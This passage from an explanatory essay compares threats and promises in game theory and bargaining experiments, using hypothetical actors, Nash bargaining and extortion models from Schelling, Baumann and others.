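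But a threat may fail. Schelling noted that the threatener may have misjudged what the target wants, or the target may not have understood the threat or may be unable to comply. He suggested making a large threat smaller by committing to carry it out only with some probability. If Ada commits to a 60 per cent chance of making the 10 units of suffering, Ben still does slightly better by paying 5 than by accepting an expected loss of 6. Her own expected loss if he refuses falls from 10 to 6, and the probability of his paying that she needs to break even falls from 67 to 55 per cent. Since suffering can be made in any quantity, she could get the same result by threatening 6 units outright. Either way, Ben now saves only one point by paying, so a small doubt about her commitment would be enough for him to refuse.

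### Using one threat on many targets

Ada uses up resources when she makes the happiness she promised, but if Ben gives in to a threat, she keeps the resources she would have used to carry it out and can threaten someone else with them. *Carrots, sticks, and the multiplication effect* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2010) calls this the multiplication effect. The 2005 draft gives the example of a criminal who threatens to destroy a $100 painting unless the owner pays $90. The owner pays, the criminal makes the same threat the next day, and the owner pays again, spending $180 in total to save a $100 painting.

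In another example, a dictator with a single bullet rules six billion people. Each values his life at 1,000, and the work the dictator demands would cost him 999. The dictator goes to them one by one, and each prefers work to death, so he never fires. The draft proves this generally. If a ruler wants *n* people to do something that costs each of them *C*, rewards must add up to at least *nC*, but a single punishment of *C* can be enough. For this to work, according to Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, the people must know the order in which the ruler will check on them. The first person then faces the whole punishment and complies, which leaves it available for the second.

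The effect disappears if the targets can coordinate. If everyone refused, the dictator could kill only one of them. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest use this to explain why curfews help governments prevent riots, and why Julius Caesar fought the tribes of north-western Europe separately, with an army smaller than their combined armies. Foresight can also remove the effect when there is only one target. If the owner of the painting had known that the criminal would keep coming back, he would have done better to let the criminal destroy it and lose only $100.

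Impartial altruists are easier to protect than the dictator's subjects. Suppose Ada sets aside 10 units for making threats and uses them to demand 5 units from each of ten people like Ben. If they all pay, she gains 50. But each of the ten values happiness no matter who produces it, so the payments lose each of them 50 points, whereas the suffering from a single refusal would lose them 10. If the first target expects the other nine demands, he should refuse for his own sake as well as everyone else's. The first of the dictator's subjects has no such reason to refuse, because he would be dying to save strangers some work. Ada could still extract something by committing to stop after one payment, or by keeping each target ignorant of the others.

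Promises of happiness can also serve many people at once. The 2005 draft deliberately excludes rewards and punishments that several people can experience together, such as the sight of a rare gorilla. But happiness is such a reward for anyone who values it wherever it occurs, so Ada can sell the same 15 units to ten buyers if they all agree to contribute. Having several people who care at the same time therefore helps a seller of happiness as much as it helps a threatener. When people share a concern, the special advantage of threats is that Ada can use them again later.

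### Profiting without gains from trade

Ben accepts a promise only if it leaves him better off, so both sides must gain. A threat only has to make refusing look worse than complying. *Carrots versus sticks* (De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci, 2009) makes this point about law enforcement. Enforcement through rewards is always Pareto efficient, meaning it leaves nobody worse off. Enforcement through punishments may fail even the weaker Kaldor-Hicks test, which requires only that the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers.

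Suppose Ben's resources are hard to transport, and Ada receives only 3 of the 5 units he sends. He would still rather pay 5 than see 10 units of suffering. Ada gains from the threat on average if he pays more than 77 per cent of the time. When he pays, they lose 2 units between them, even though nobody has produced any suffering. To get the same 3 units with a promise, Ada would have to give Ben something that is worth more than 5 units to him but takes her less than 3 to provide.

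This is probably the most important difference for actors with linear values, who may have little to offer each other but much to threaten each other with.

*Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann's essay on preventing suffering on a vast scale, argues that extortion and trade nevertheless have the same payoff structure. Once Ada has committed herself to the threat, she and Ben will have 180 points between them if he refuses and 200 if he pays. They bargain over how to divide the 20 points, just as a buyer and a seller bargain over the gains from a sale. Unlike those gains, the 20 points are at stake only because Ada first arranged for them to be lost if Ben refuses.

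According to Baumann, the differences that matter in practice lie outside the payoffs of a single encounter. Someone known for making deals will attract people with more deals to offer, while someone known for giving in will attract more threats. People who expect to trade will also make trading easier, while those who expect threats will try to make them unprofitable long before anyone makes one. Because giving in can attract more threats, a target who expects them has to count more than the first sum demanded. If paying Ada 5 units would lead her to demand another 5, and Ben would pay that too, he would lose 10 units in total by giving in.

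### How much does each side need to know?

Hurting someone may take less knowledge than benefiting them. Anyone who promises happiness in exchange for something has to satisfy the other party's idea of happiness. But people who disagree about what makes life good often agree that agony is bad. The same threat might therefore work on many strangers who would each want a different promise.

This is plausible, but it rests on intuition rather than evidence. Ben will also have views about which physical structures can suffer, and he may not believe that Ada's would. She may also know that he dislikes suffering without knowing how much he would give her to prevent it. If she asks for too much when making a promise, he turns it down and she can try again, but if she asks for too much when making a threat, she has to waste 10 units carrying it out or show that she was bluffing.

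Ignorance of this kind is one of the main reasons Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest give for preferring rewards. In their example, compliance with a rule is worth $100 to society and costs one person $90 and another $110, but the ruler can't tell which is which. If she offers a reward of $100, the second person doesn't take part. If she threatens a $100 punishment, he still doesn't comply, and she has to punish him even though his compliance would have cost more than it was worth. Ada would face the same problem if she broadcast a threat to civilisations she knew little about. She would lose 10 units for each one that couldn't comply or didn't care enough to.

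She also has to find out whether her targets have complied. Slantchev distinguishes between deterrence, which aims to stop someone from acting, and compellence, which aims to make them act. Threats usually suit deterrence better. The United States could threaten the Soviet Union with war if it invaded Western Europe, and then wait. Deterring it with a promise would have meant sending aid for every year without an invasion, and the aid might have made the Soviet Union strong enough to invade. To make someone act, however, a threatener has to set a deadline, and the target can stall. Someone hoping for a reward will come forward with proof that they have complied.

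Ada wants Ben to hand over resources, so by this reasoning a promise would often work better for her, if she had one worth making. If she wanted him to stay out of a certain galaxy, a threat would work better. Ben may try to deceive her in either case. Baumann mentions targets who misrepresent their values, or who pretend to give in while sabotaging what the threatener wants.

### What discourages threats

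Carrying out a threat brings Ada nothing directly. In *A game-theoretic rendering of promises and threats*, Klein and O'Flaherty (1993) used game theory to formalise some of Schelling's ideas. But according to *Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025), Klein and O'Flaherty assumed that the threatener could commit herself or would be believed. That assumption favours threats, because a threatener may be unable to commit.

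*Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) models a threatener who can commit neither to carrying out her threat if the victim refuses to pay nor to holding back if he pays. If carrying out the threat would leave her worse off, it can't extract any money. If carrying it out would benefit her, its success depends on whether she can repeat it after being paid. Ada would be worse off if she carried out her threat, so without some means of commitment she would get nothing. Anger can make humans willing to carry out a threat even when doing so leaves them worse off, as Dufwenberg and colleagues argue, but there is no reason to assume that every powerful actor has an equivalent.

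Promises also need commitment, and Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest regard the problem as symmetrical. A ruler may withhold a reward that someone has earned, or collect a fine from someone who complied. The remedies are less symmetrical in Ada's case. Instalments can keep her honest in a trade, but if Ben refused and she carried out the threat in instalments, each one would be a loss to her. Her only reason to continue would be to impress Ben or her next target. Baumann notes that a threatener can prove she is serious by carrying out part of the threat, but that this won't work if the harm can occur only long after the conflict is over.

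It is also unclear whether threateners would benefit if actors could predict each other better. If two actors can read each other's source code, a target that never gives in may deter threats, while a threatener that always carries out its threats may persuade the target to give in. Baumann considers both outcomes equally plausible at first sight. He also mentions an argument that the worse predictor may have the advantage, because the better predictor can see its commitments and has to respond to them.

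Retaliation can make a threat much less attractive. In Baumann's main example, Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500, and she demands $1,000 for not pressing it. Baumann expects extortion to work well only if the threatener has much more to gain than to lose, the target has little to gain by refusing compared with what he could lose, and carrying out the threat hurts the target much more than the threatener. Alice's threat fits all three conditions well. Suppose Bob also has a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. Pressing Alice's button then effectively costs her $2,500 and Bob $11,000 (Baumann allows Bob to go into debt).

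| Threat | Threatener's possible gain per unit at risk | Harm to target per unit of cost to threatener | Compliance needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, if Bob can't retaliate | 2 | 20 | 33% |
| Alice, if Bob is certain to retaliate | 0.4 | 4.4 | 71% |
| Ada, demanding 5 and threatening 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 67% |

Alice can fail up to two times in three without losing on average if Bob has no button, but only about two times in seven if he has one. By these measures Ada's threat is a poor one, because at *w* = 1 it hurts her as much as it hurts Ben. If he could retaliate after a refusal and leave her another 5 units worse off, she would need him to give in more than 75 per cent of the time. The counterthreat has to be credible too, but Baumann thinks people find it easier to commit to retaliation than to extortion. He suggests the fear of prosecution is one of the main reasons extortion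 is fairly rare in our society.

A threatener may also lose trading partners. If Ada made a threat and lost two sales of happiness, each at a profit of 2, because people no longer wanted to deal with her, the threat would be worth making only if Ben gave in more than 93 per cent of the time. If she lost three sales, it would not be worth making even if he were certain to give in. Baumann expects threats to harm the threatener's reputation in most cases, though he admits that members of a mafia may gain respect by carrying out theirs. Actors with linear values may also have so few opportunities to trade that losing them hardly matters.

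People will also avoid relationships in which others can threaten them. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest point out that punishments leave people worse off than before whether or not they comply, which discourages them from taking part in the activity, while generous rewards attract them. Ben might avoid all contact with Ada, or build up resources that are of no use to a threatener, such as knowledge, as Baumann suggests potential targets do. But he can't withdraw completely if she can create suffering somewhere he can't reach and let him know about it.

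### When many people care about the same thing

Ada might expect a threat to be more profitable if many people care about suffering. Suppose ten people would each give up a tenth of a unit of resources to prevent one unit of suffering. If Ada threatens to cause 10 units of suffering, each of them would give up to 1 unit of resources to stop her, or up to 10 in total. So she demands half a unit from each, or 5 in total. But each person would rather keep the half-unit and let the others contribute.

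If eight of them pay and two refuse, Ada receives 4 units. Carrying out the threat would cost her 10 and punish the eight who paid, but if she doesn't carry it out, all ten will learn that they can refuse safely. Baumann argues that uncertainty about what she will do makes everyone less willing to give in, since the worst outcome for a target is to pay and then see the harm done anyway.

Free-riding also undermines the market for happiness, so it does not by itself make promises more common. But a threatener loses more than a seller when too few people pay. A seller who finds too few buyers for the happiness she offers keeps her resources and builds monuments, while a threatener in the same position loses either 10 units or her credibility. Free-riding doesn't arise among people like Ben, who want nothing for themselves and care only about the total, because they would all want the same demands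 met, whoever had the money.

Baumann also considers what would happen if Alice's button destroyed $1,000 belonging to each of ten people, instead of $10,000 belonging to Bob. If the ten don't help one another, she can threaten them one at a time. If they all retaliate when she threatens any one of them, she has less to gain from each victim and just as much to lose. He wonders whether Bob could protect himself by splitting into many agents with the same values, which an advanced AI system might be able to do, but he isn't confident that this would be better than joining with others.

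Competition among threateners is worse for Ben than competition among sellers of happiness. Threateners may compete by making larger and larger threats, which Baumann calls a threat auction, rather than by lowering their demands. With 100 units, Ben can pay at most twenty people who demand 5 each, so a twenty-first would have to carry out her threat or back down. Baumann doubts that such auctions would work well for the threateners, because the more of them there are, the more a target gains from a reputation for never paying.

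Law offers a rough test of the idea that threats are more common because they take fewer resources. *The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks* (De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci, 2013) finds that modern legal systems increasingly use rewards, although punishments seem to take fewer resources because rulers mostly don't have to apply them. It finds the same trend in parenting. The paper argues that this happens because rulers in a complex society know less about what each person can do, and often need a lot from a few people, such as the owners of land in the path of a new road. Ada has no duty to be fair to Ben, so a change in how states treat their citizens is weak evidence about her. But it does suggest that when people know less about one another, they may not choose the method that seems to take fewer resources.

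### Making threats and carrying them out

Let *g* be the profit Ada expects from the best promise she could make instead of a threat, and let *r* be her loss from the lost trade and hostility that the threat would cause, whether or not Ben gives in. She does better with the threat if 15*p* − 10 − *r* is greater than *g*, so *p* must be above (10 + *r* + *g*)/15.

| Ada's situation | *g* | *r* | Compliance needed for a threat to be the better choice |
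|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to trade, and no cost to her reputation | 0 | 0 | 67% |
| She could sell happiness at a profit of 2 | 2 | 0 | 80% |
| Nothing to trade, but the threat costs her 3 in other dealings | 0 | 3 | 87% |
| Both | 2 | 3 | No level is high enough |

Threats are therefore most likely to outnumber promises among actors who can commit themselves, have little to trade, know their targets well and don't expect others to punish them. The balance shifts towards promises if each side can more efficiently make something the other wants, if they expect to keep dealing with one another, or if the victims' friends are powerful. A higher *w* shifts the balance back towards threats, because Ada can demand more by threatening the same amount of suffering.

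The number of threats is a poor guide to the amount of suffering, however. If Ada judges her targets correctly and makes only profitable threats of this size, fewer than a third will end in refusal. Suppose she makes 100 threats and 5 per cent of the targets refuse. She carries out five threats and creates 50 units of suffering. If she makes 20 threats and 30 per cent of the targets refuse, she carries out six and creates 60 units. A change that makes targets harder to predict could reduce the number of threats but increase the suffering.

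Every promise that Ben accepts and Ada keeps produces happiness, whereas a successful threat creates no suffering. But a successful threat still takes resources from someone who would have used them well. In the case with 100 threats, the 95 targets who gave in would have turned their payments into 475 units of happiness, so most of the damage would come from the threats that worked.

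## What do experiments with people show about threats and promises?

Whether Ada benefits from her threat depends on how often targets give in and whether she would carry it out if they refused. Psychologists and economists have measured both in games played for small sums of money. Early experiments let players block or hurt each other, while later ones mostly let them send messages, and threats look rather different in the two kinds of experiment.

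### Giving people the means to harm

In 1960 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss published an experiment in which two players each ran an imaginary trucking company. According to PsyBlog's *Negotiation In Psychology* (2023), each player had to deliver goods as quickly as possible to make money. The short route had a stretch of road that both trucks needed, and the alternative was much longer. In one version neither player could stop the other's truck. In another, one player had a gate that could block the shared road, and in a third both players had gates.

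Ramsey (1974), in *Social Psychological Threat Research*, reports that pairs did best with no gates, worse with one, and worst with two. *The Face of Bargaining* reports the same order for a two-person bargaining game with the same three conditions. Letting the players talk to each other didn't make up for the damage from the gates.

Baumann's reasoning about retaliation implies that a second gate should have made the owner of the first more cautious. Deutsch and Krauss instead expected a threatened player to see the other as hostile and to make threats in return or refuse to yield, and their results fitted this. Later experiments found that people were more likely to retaliate if they would otherwise lose face in front of an audience that mattered to them. But Ramsey also describes a 1965 study by Hornstein in which players of equal strength threatened each other much less than unequal players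 did, so the power to retaliate does sometimes restrain people. By 1973 Deutsch thought that threats need not make bargaining worse, for example if the target accepts the threatener's right to make the demand.

The trucking game is also an imperfect test of threats, because a player could shut a gate without demanding anything. It shows what can happen when rivals have a way to do harm, whether or not they use it to make conditional threats.

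Explicit threats did better in a game modelled on two competing firms. Stech, McClintock and Moss (1984), in *The effectiveness of the carrot and the stick in increasing dyadic outcomes*, let some pairs send threats, some promises, some both and some neither. Pairs with only threats earned the most, followed by those with both, those with only promises and those with neither. Players used threats to settle on choices profitable for both and fined anyone who departed from them, but they used promises to trick each other. In this game a threat could protect an arrangement both players wanted, whereas a gate mainly helped one player get ahead of the other.

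### Keeping promises and dropping threats

Promises did much better in an experiment in Stockholm. Ellingsen and Johannesson (2004), in *Promises, Threats and Fairness*, paired 206 business and economics students, who each played once and anonymously. One student, the seller, could invest 60 Swedish kronor (about $8) to create 100 kronor. The other student, the buyer, then proposed how to divide the 100. If the seller rejected the proposal, neither got any of the 100 and the seller lost the 60. If both players were selfish, the seller would not invest, because the seller would expect the buyer to offer almost nothing, knowing that the seller would accept any positive offer.

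In some pairs, the seller could send a message with the investment, and so could threaten the buyer. In others, the buyer could send a message before the seller decided whether to invest, and so could make a promise.

| | No messages | Seller could write | Buyer could write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 40 | 33 | 30 |
| Sellers who invested | 35% | 64% | 53% |
| Average offer to sellers who invested (kronor) | 49 | 63 | 70 |
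| Average profit of sellers who invested (kronor) | −13 | −6 | +9 |

Seventeen of the 30 buyers promised the seller 70 or 80 kronor. Ten of the sellers who received these promises invested, and all ten buyers kept their word. Of the 21 sellers who invested and were allowed to write to the buyer, nine threatened to reject any offer below the amount they suggested. Four buyers complied. The other five offered less, but only one of their sellers carried out the threat. Another, who had threatened to reject anything below 80 kronor, accepted 30.

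These numbers are small, and nobody knows what the other seven buyers would have done if the sellers had invested. A referee suggested that sellers might have been able to tell which promises were false. Ellingsen and Johannesson doubt that people can tell this from a short note, but they accept that settling the question would take another experiment. The promises may also have persuaded few sellers, since six of the 13 who received no such promise invested anyway.

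Ellingsen and Johannesson explain the difference with a model in which people dislike both breaking their word and unequal outcomes. Suppose breaking one's word feels as bad as losing 20 kronor. Each krona the seller is behind bothers her as much as losing half a krona, and each krona the buyer is ahead bothers him as much as losing a quarter of a krona. Without messages, the buyer would offer 25 kronor, the least the seller would accept.

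Concern for fairness makes the buyer's promise stronger but the seller's threat weaker. Each krona that passes between the players changes the gap between them by two. An extra krona is therefore worth only half a krona to the buyer, who dislikes getting further ahead, but two to the seller, who is catching up. A dislike of lying worth 20 kronor can make the buyer keep a promise to pay 20 ÷ ½ = 40 kronor more, or 65 in total, but it lets the seller credibly threaten to reject only offers up to 20 ÷ 2 = 10 kronor higher, or 35 in total.

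This result depends on who makes the threat or promise. The buyer made promises from the stronger position, and the seller made threats from the weaker one. Ellingsen and Johannesson suggest testing the opposite arrangement, as when a hostage makes promises and a kidnapper makes threats. Ada would be more like the kidnapper, and she doesn't mind inequality.

### When anger makes a threat credible

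People carried out their threats more often in a larger experiment. In *Credible Threats*, a draft paper by Dufwenberg and colleagues, 294 people at Virginia Tech played 20 rounds with changing partners. The first player could split $20 in the second player's favour or grab most of it. In one version, sharing gave the first player $7 and the second $13, while grabbing gave them $17 and $3. After a grab, the second player could accept the smaller amount or destroy all the money. In half the sessions, the second player could send a message before the first player chose.

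About 54 per cent of the messages were threats. First players shared after 61 per cent of the threats and 41 per cent of the other messages. When first players grabbed despite a threat, second players destroyed the money 43 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent when first players grabbed after some other message. Sending a message raised the second player's earnings and lowered the first player's. Together, the two earned $1.05 more on average because second players destroyed less money overall.

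Dufwenberg and colleagues explain this with a model of anger. A player is frustrated by the difference between the money she expected and the most she can still get. Her satisfaction is

her own money − *θ* × her frustration × the other player's money,

where *θ* measures how prone she is to anger. Suppose the second player expected $13, but after a grab can get only $3. Her frustration is 10, so accepting is worth 3 − *θ* × 10 × 17 to her, while destroying the money is worth 0. She will destroy it if *θ* is above 3/170, or about 0.018. If she had expected the grab, she would feel no frustration and would accept the $3.

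A threat can therefore become credible because the threatener expects it to work, and so is angry when she doesn't get the $13 she counted on. The experiment partly supports this. Players who reported more anger destroyed the money more often, and players who had mostly sent threats reported slightly more anger when the first player grabbed. But second players destroyed the money after about 30 per cent of grabs whether or not they could send messages. People who said they were willing to punish unfair treatment also sent more threats, which may explain some of the difference between threats and other messages.

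People were also less likely to retaliate out of anger when it cost them more money. In the sessions with messages, second players destroyed the money after about half of the grabs when doing so cost them $1, but after only about a fifth when it cost them $5. Even at $5, the other player lost $15, three times as much as they did. Ada gives up one unit of resources for every point she takes from Ben when *w* is 1, so these results suggest that an angry human in her position would often back down.

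The same three researchers, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, applied the theory to promises in *Promises and Punishment* (2025). They had 200 people play 20 rounds of a game in which the first player could keep $5 or invest it. After an investment, the second player could share the proceeds or take more for himself. If he took more, the first player could accept this or destroy everything. When second players could send a message, investment rose from 74 to 80 per cent, and sharing after an investment rose from 63 to 75 per cent.

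First players were more likely to destroy the money after a broken promise. Promises may therefore have worked partly because breaking them was risky, although other economists explain promise-keeping by guilt or by a dislike of breaking one's word. The evidence for anger is again incomplete. First players who expected more sharing were more likely to destroy the money when they didn't get it, but this link was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for differences between individuals. The link did persist in the plans players reported before they acted.

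### Threats that cost nothing to make

People also respond to threats from someone who has no reputation to protect. Tingley and Walter (2011), in *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, set up a game in which a defender faced eight challengers in turn. Each challenger decided whether to enter the defender's territory, and the defender decided whether to fight. A third of the defenders would gain by fighting and the rest would lose, but challengers didn't know which kind they faced. After several repetitions, defenders could also send each challenger a private message saying whether they would fight. Later challengers wouldn't see the message, so being caught bluffing couldn't hurt the defender.

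Defenders almost always sent a threat. Without messages, 83 per cent of first challengers entered, but after a threat only 38 per cent did. Defenders also became more willing to fight the first challenger, although this change fell just short of statistical significance. All the players played without messages first, so experience could explain some of the difference.

Threats stopped deterring challengers after the second round, when challengers could see how the defender had treated others. *Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2019) describes a similar pattern in an experiment by Masclet and colleagues, in which threats made people contribute more to a shared fund but lost some of their effect with repetition. If Ben can see what Ada did after earlier refusals, her record will probably matter more to him than anything she says, but in a first encounter he has much less evidence to judge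 her by.

### Dread and loss

People may respond more strongly to threats because they feel bad prospects more keenly than good ones. Chris Dawson of the University of Bath and Sam Johnson of the University of Waterloo analysed survey data from 1991 to 2024 on nearly 14,000 people in the United Kingdom. They found that dread of a future financial loss was more than six times as strong as the pleasure of looking forward to an equal gain. Losses that had already happened felt about twice as strong as equal gains, which agrees with earlier work on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains.

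Suppose someone counts every loss double, including any payment they make. A promise of $10 could persuade them to pay at most $5, because losing $5 matters as much to them as gaining $10. A threat to take $10 could persuade them to pay up to $10, because the payment and the harm are both losses and both count double. Loss aversion would then make threats more effective than promises of the same size, even without dread.

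However, Dawson and Johnson's data concern people's own finances rather than bargaining, and the sixfold difference is in what people feel, which may not match what they would pay. People with stronger dread were also less willing to wait for an outcome. That might make a target pay at once to end the suspense, but it might equally make them avoid the threatener or refuse early, especially if paying could bring another demand.

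### Which do people use more often?

None of these experiments directly measured how often people choose threats over promises when both are available. The Stockholm figures come close, with 17 of 30 buyers making promises and nine of 21 sellers making threats, but each role had a use for only one of the two. Stech and colleagues gave some pairs both options, but they mainly report earnings and how players used the messages.

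Ramsey's review comes closest to an answer. It cites three studies from the early 1970s, which found that people who were much stronger than their targets tended to prefer threats to promises. This fits the expectation that threats appeal to people who lose little by making them. But experimenters decide how much people lose by making a threat or promise and what it can achieve, so even an exact count of threats and promises would partly reflect the design of the game and would be weak evidence of how often threats occur elsewhere.

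### Bargainers without human emotions

Anger, guilt and a dislike of lying made these players do things that selfish players would not. Without those motives, the Stockholm buyers would have no reason to keep their promises, and the Virginia players would have no reason to destroy their own money. So although all ten buyers kept their promises and four out of five sellers backed down, these results give us no reason to expect Ada to keep her promises or drop her threats.

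Loss aversion and dread may not carry over either. Ben could have a high *w*, and so be easy to threaten, without feeling any dread. These experiments also didn't test threats like the one made by Schelling's man on the porch, where the person threatened cares only about what happens to someone else.

The effects of cost and information are more likely to carry over. Any actor has less reason to carry out a threat when doing so uses more resources, unless it has bound itself completely. Any target that doesn't know what kind of actor it faces may learn something from a threat if some kinds are more likely than others to send one. In the entry game, Tingley and Walter suggest that a threat may have shown that the defender understood how to play. A threat wouldn't show this if all the actors understood the game perfectly and could send the same message for free.

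## How does the power to harm change a bargain when no threat is carried out?

So far Ada has set the terms, and Ben has accepted or refused them. Two powerful actors might instead negotiate over everything they own, with both making offers. Ada's ability to cause suffering could then get her a better deal even if she never mentions it, because both of them know what she could do if the talks failed. Game theorists have a standard way to calculate how much that ability improves her deal.

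### Nash's bargaining solution

In *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash (1950) considered two people who could work together in more than one way that benefits both. He assumed that both are highly rational, know each other's preferences and bargain equally well. The disagreement point is what each person gets if they fail to agree.

Nash then listed conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet. There should be no other agreement that both parties would prefer. If their situations are symmetrical, they should gain equally. If they would choose a certain agreement from a large set, they should also choose it from any subset that contains it. The result should not depend on the scale used to measure each person's preferences. He proved that the only rule that meets all these conditions is to choose the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over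 the disagreement point.

In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack have no money and can only swap belongings. Under his rule, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 on his scale and Jack gains 5 on his, for a product of 60. If they could also pay each other, and each extra unit of money was worth about the same to them however much they had, they would make equal profits in money. Similarly, when Ada was the better producer and could make 15 units of happiness from 10 units of resources, Nash's rule would have set the price at 12.5, so that each side gained 2.5.

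None of this involves threats, because Nash assumed at this stage that neither person could affect the other without the other's consent.

### Choosing what happens if talks fail

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, dropped that assumption. Each side first chooses what it will do if the talks fail. These two choices determine the disagreement point, and the parties then bargain from there as before. They can enforce any agreement they reach, and they must carry out their threats if they reach none.

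The result is simple if payoffs are freely transferable, as they are between Ada and Ben, since a unit of resources is worth one point to either of them. Let *S* be the total number of points available, and let *a* and *b* be Ada's and Ben's scores at the disagreement point. An agreement adds *S* − *a* − *b* points, which they divide equally. Ada therefore receives

*a* + (*S* − *a* − *b*)/2 = (*S* + *a* − *b*)/2,

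and Ben receives (*S* − *a* + *b*)/2. With *S* fixed, only the gap between *a* and *b* matters. Ada can gain by choosing a fallback that hurts her, provided it hurts Ben more.

Suppose Ada can spend at most 10 units on suffering, and Ben has no way of hurting her. The total available is 200. If *w* is 1, her threat puts the disagreement point at 90 for each of them, so each still gets 100. If *w* is 3, Ben would lose 30 points from the same 10 units. The disagreement point is then 90 for Ada and 70 for Ben, so she gets (200 + 90 − 70)/2 = 110 and he gets 90.

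In general, if Ada can spend *s* units on suffering, Ben gives her (*w* − 1) × *s*/2. Under even bargaining, the power to harm therefore benefits its holder only when the victim would lose more from the harm than the maker would. That could happen because Ben gives priority to preventing suffering, or because suffering takes fewer resources to make than happiness. When *w* is 3, nobody makes any suffering, but Ben has only 90 units left for happiness. That is below his baseline of 100, so Ada is threatening him by the definition used here, even if they talk politely.

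All this depends on Ada being bound to her fallback. If Ben knows that Ada would go back to building monuments after failed talks, the disagreement point and the result are both 100 for each, whatever the value of *w*. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) finds that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the parties deal with each other repeatedly and can make contracts. Nash's formula may therefore suit long-term neighbours better than strangers who meet once.

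### Even bargaining and final demands

In earlier examples, Ada could profit from threats at *w* = 1 because she made a single demand that Ben could only accept or refuse. If she is committed to producing 10 units of suffering unless he pays, he will pay up to 10*w* units to stop her. The table compares this kind of demand with even bargaining. The last column shows the upper limit of what she could get, since Ben must be slightly better off paying than refusing.

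| *w* | Ada and Ben if she makes 10 units of suffering | Result of even bargaining | Limit of a final demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90, 95 | 100, 100 | 105, 95 |
| 1 | 90, 90 | 100, 100 | 110, 90 |
| 3 | 90, 70 | 110, 90 | 130, 70 |
| 5 | 90, 50 | 120, 80 | 150, 50 |

At *w* = 0.5, Ada would lose by bringing the threat into even bargaining, so she leaves it out.

The two kinds of bargaining differ in who gets the points that an agreement saves, which come to 20 at *w* = 1. If Ada and Ben divide them equally, Ada only recovers the points she would have lost by carrying out her threat. If she takes nearly all of them, she gains nearly 10 points overall. In general, she gains if her share of the points saved is more than 1/(1 + *w*), which is a half at *w* = 1 but only a quarter at *w* = 3. So when Ben cares a great deal about suffering, Ada can gain even if she bargains rather badly.

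It is unclear which kind of bargaining to expect between very powerful actors. Nash's model lets Ada bind herself to a threat but not to a price, though a device that could do one could presumably do the other. But Ben might also have such a device and bind himself to pay no more than 1 unit. If both bound themselves at once, their commitments could be incompatible, like those of Schelling's two bargainers who dealt by post. An even division is a reasonable guess when neither side can commit first, but probably a poor one when one side can.

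### Who loses

The people who care most about suffering lose the most. Ben gives up nothing at *w* = 1, 10 units at *w* = 3 and 20 at *w* = 5. At *w* = 21 he would hand over everything he has, although Ada could use only a tenth of her resources to cause suffering. He loses his resources because of the same concern that would have led him to use them well.

The same problem can arise without money. Suppose an altruistic group that cares about suffering everywhere and a group with only local concerns must choose between two plans. Compared with the status quo, plan A is worth 2 points to the altruists and 10 to the others, and plan B is worth 4 and 6. Nash's rule selects plan B, because 4 × 6 is more than 2 × 10. But suppose the disagreement point is the worst outcome anyone could bring about, which is 10,000 points worse than the status quo for the altruists and 2 points worse for the others.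 Plan A is now worth 10,002 and 12, and plan B is worth 10,004 and 8. The rule now selects plan A, because the altruists gain so much from either plan that the 2-point difference between the plans for them hardly affects the product.

Groups of mildly concerned people can also make themselves vulnerable to threats by acting together. For example, ten people might mostly want things for themselves, but each be willing to give up 0.3 units of resources to prevent one unit of suffering. Ada gains nothing by threatening any one of them in an even bargain, because creating 10 units of suffering would use 10 units of her resources, and that person would give up only 3 to prevent it. If the ten bargain as one, they would give up as much as 30 between them to prevent the same suffering, and the bargain would give Ada 10.

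People who are unwilling to threaten in return also lose. Suppose Ben could spend 10 units to destroy 30 units' worth of Ada's monuments. If both threatened each other at *w* = 3, each would score 60 at the disagreement point and get 100 from the bargain. If Ben refused on principle to threaten her, he would get 10 units less from the bargain.

Because Ada cares about monuments, Ben can threaten them without threatening anyone's happiness. If she cared about her own comfort instead, he would have to threaten to make her suffer. With thirty units of suffering, she would lose 30 points, but at *w* = 3 he would lose 90, plus the 10 units of resources he used. Making that threat would weaken his position far more than hers. An altruist's concern for everyone therefore makes him easier to threaten and leaves him with fewer threats of his own.

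### The coco value

Economists have also proposed bargaining solutions as recommendations that an arbitrator could apply or the parties could adopt themselves. One is the coco value, short for "cooperative-competitive value", which Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai present in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2011). They split any two-person game with transferable payoffs into two parts. In the cooperative part, both players receive the average of their payoffs, so they want the same thing. In the competitive part, each receives half the difference between their own payoff and the other's, so one player's gain is the other's loss. A player's coco value is the best result of the cooperative part plus that player's result in the competitive part when both play it well.

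Two hot-dog sellers illustrate how the coco value works. Each can set up at an airport with 40 customers or on a beach with 100. The first makes $1 per customer and the second makes $2, and if they choose the same place, they share its customers equally. Acting independently, both go to the beach and make $50 and $100. They would make the most in total, $240, if the first went to the airport and the second had the beach. The coco value starts by splitting that total equally, which gives each seller $120. It then adjusts the split according to what would happen if each tried to out-earn the other by as much as possible. Both would choose the beach, where the second seller makes $50 more, so half of that difference, $25, moves from the first seller to the second. The first ends up with $95 and the second with $145. Because the first seller earns only $40 at the airport, the second has to pay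 the first $55.

Nash's formula gives the same figures, since (240 + 50 − 100)/2 is 95. Kalai and Kalai show that several solutions economists had developed separately agree once the players can pay each other. In *Cooperative strategic games*, Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) give a formula for any number of players that matches the coco value when there are two.

The coco value requires binding agreements, side payments and players who don't mind risk. The stronger party has little reason to object to it, because the weaker party compensates it for the difference in strength. The weaker party can accept it because it is at least as good as the breakdown they would otherwise face.

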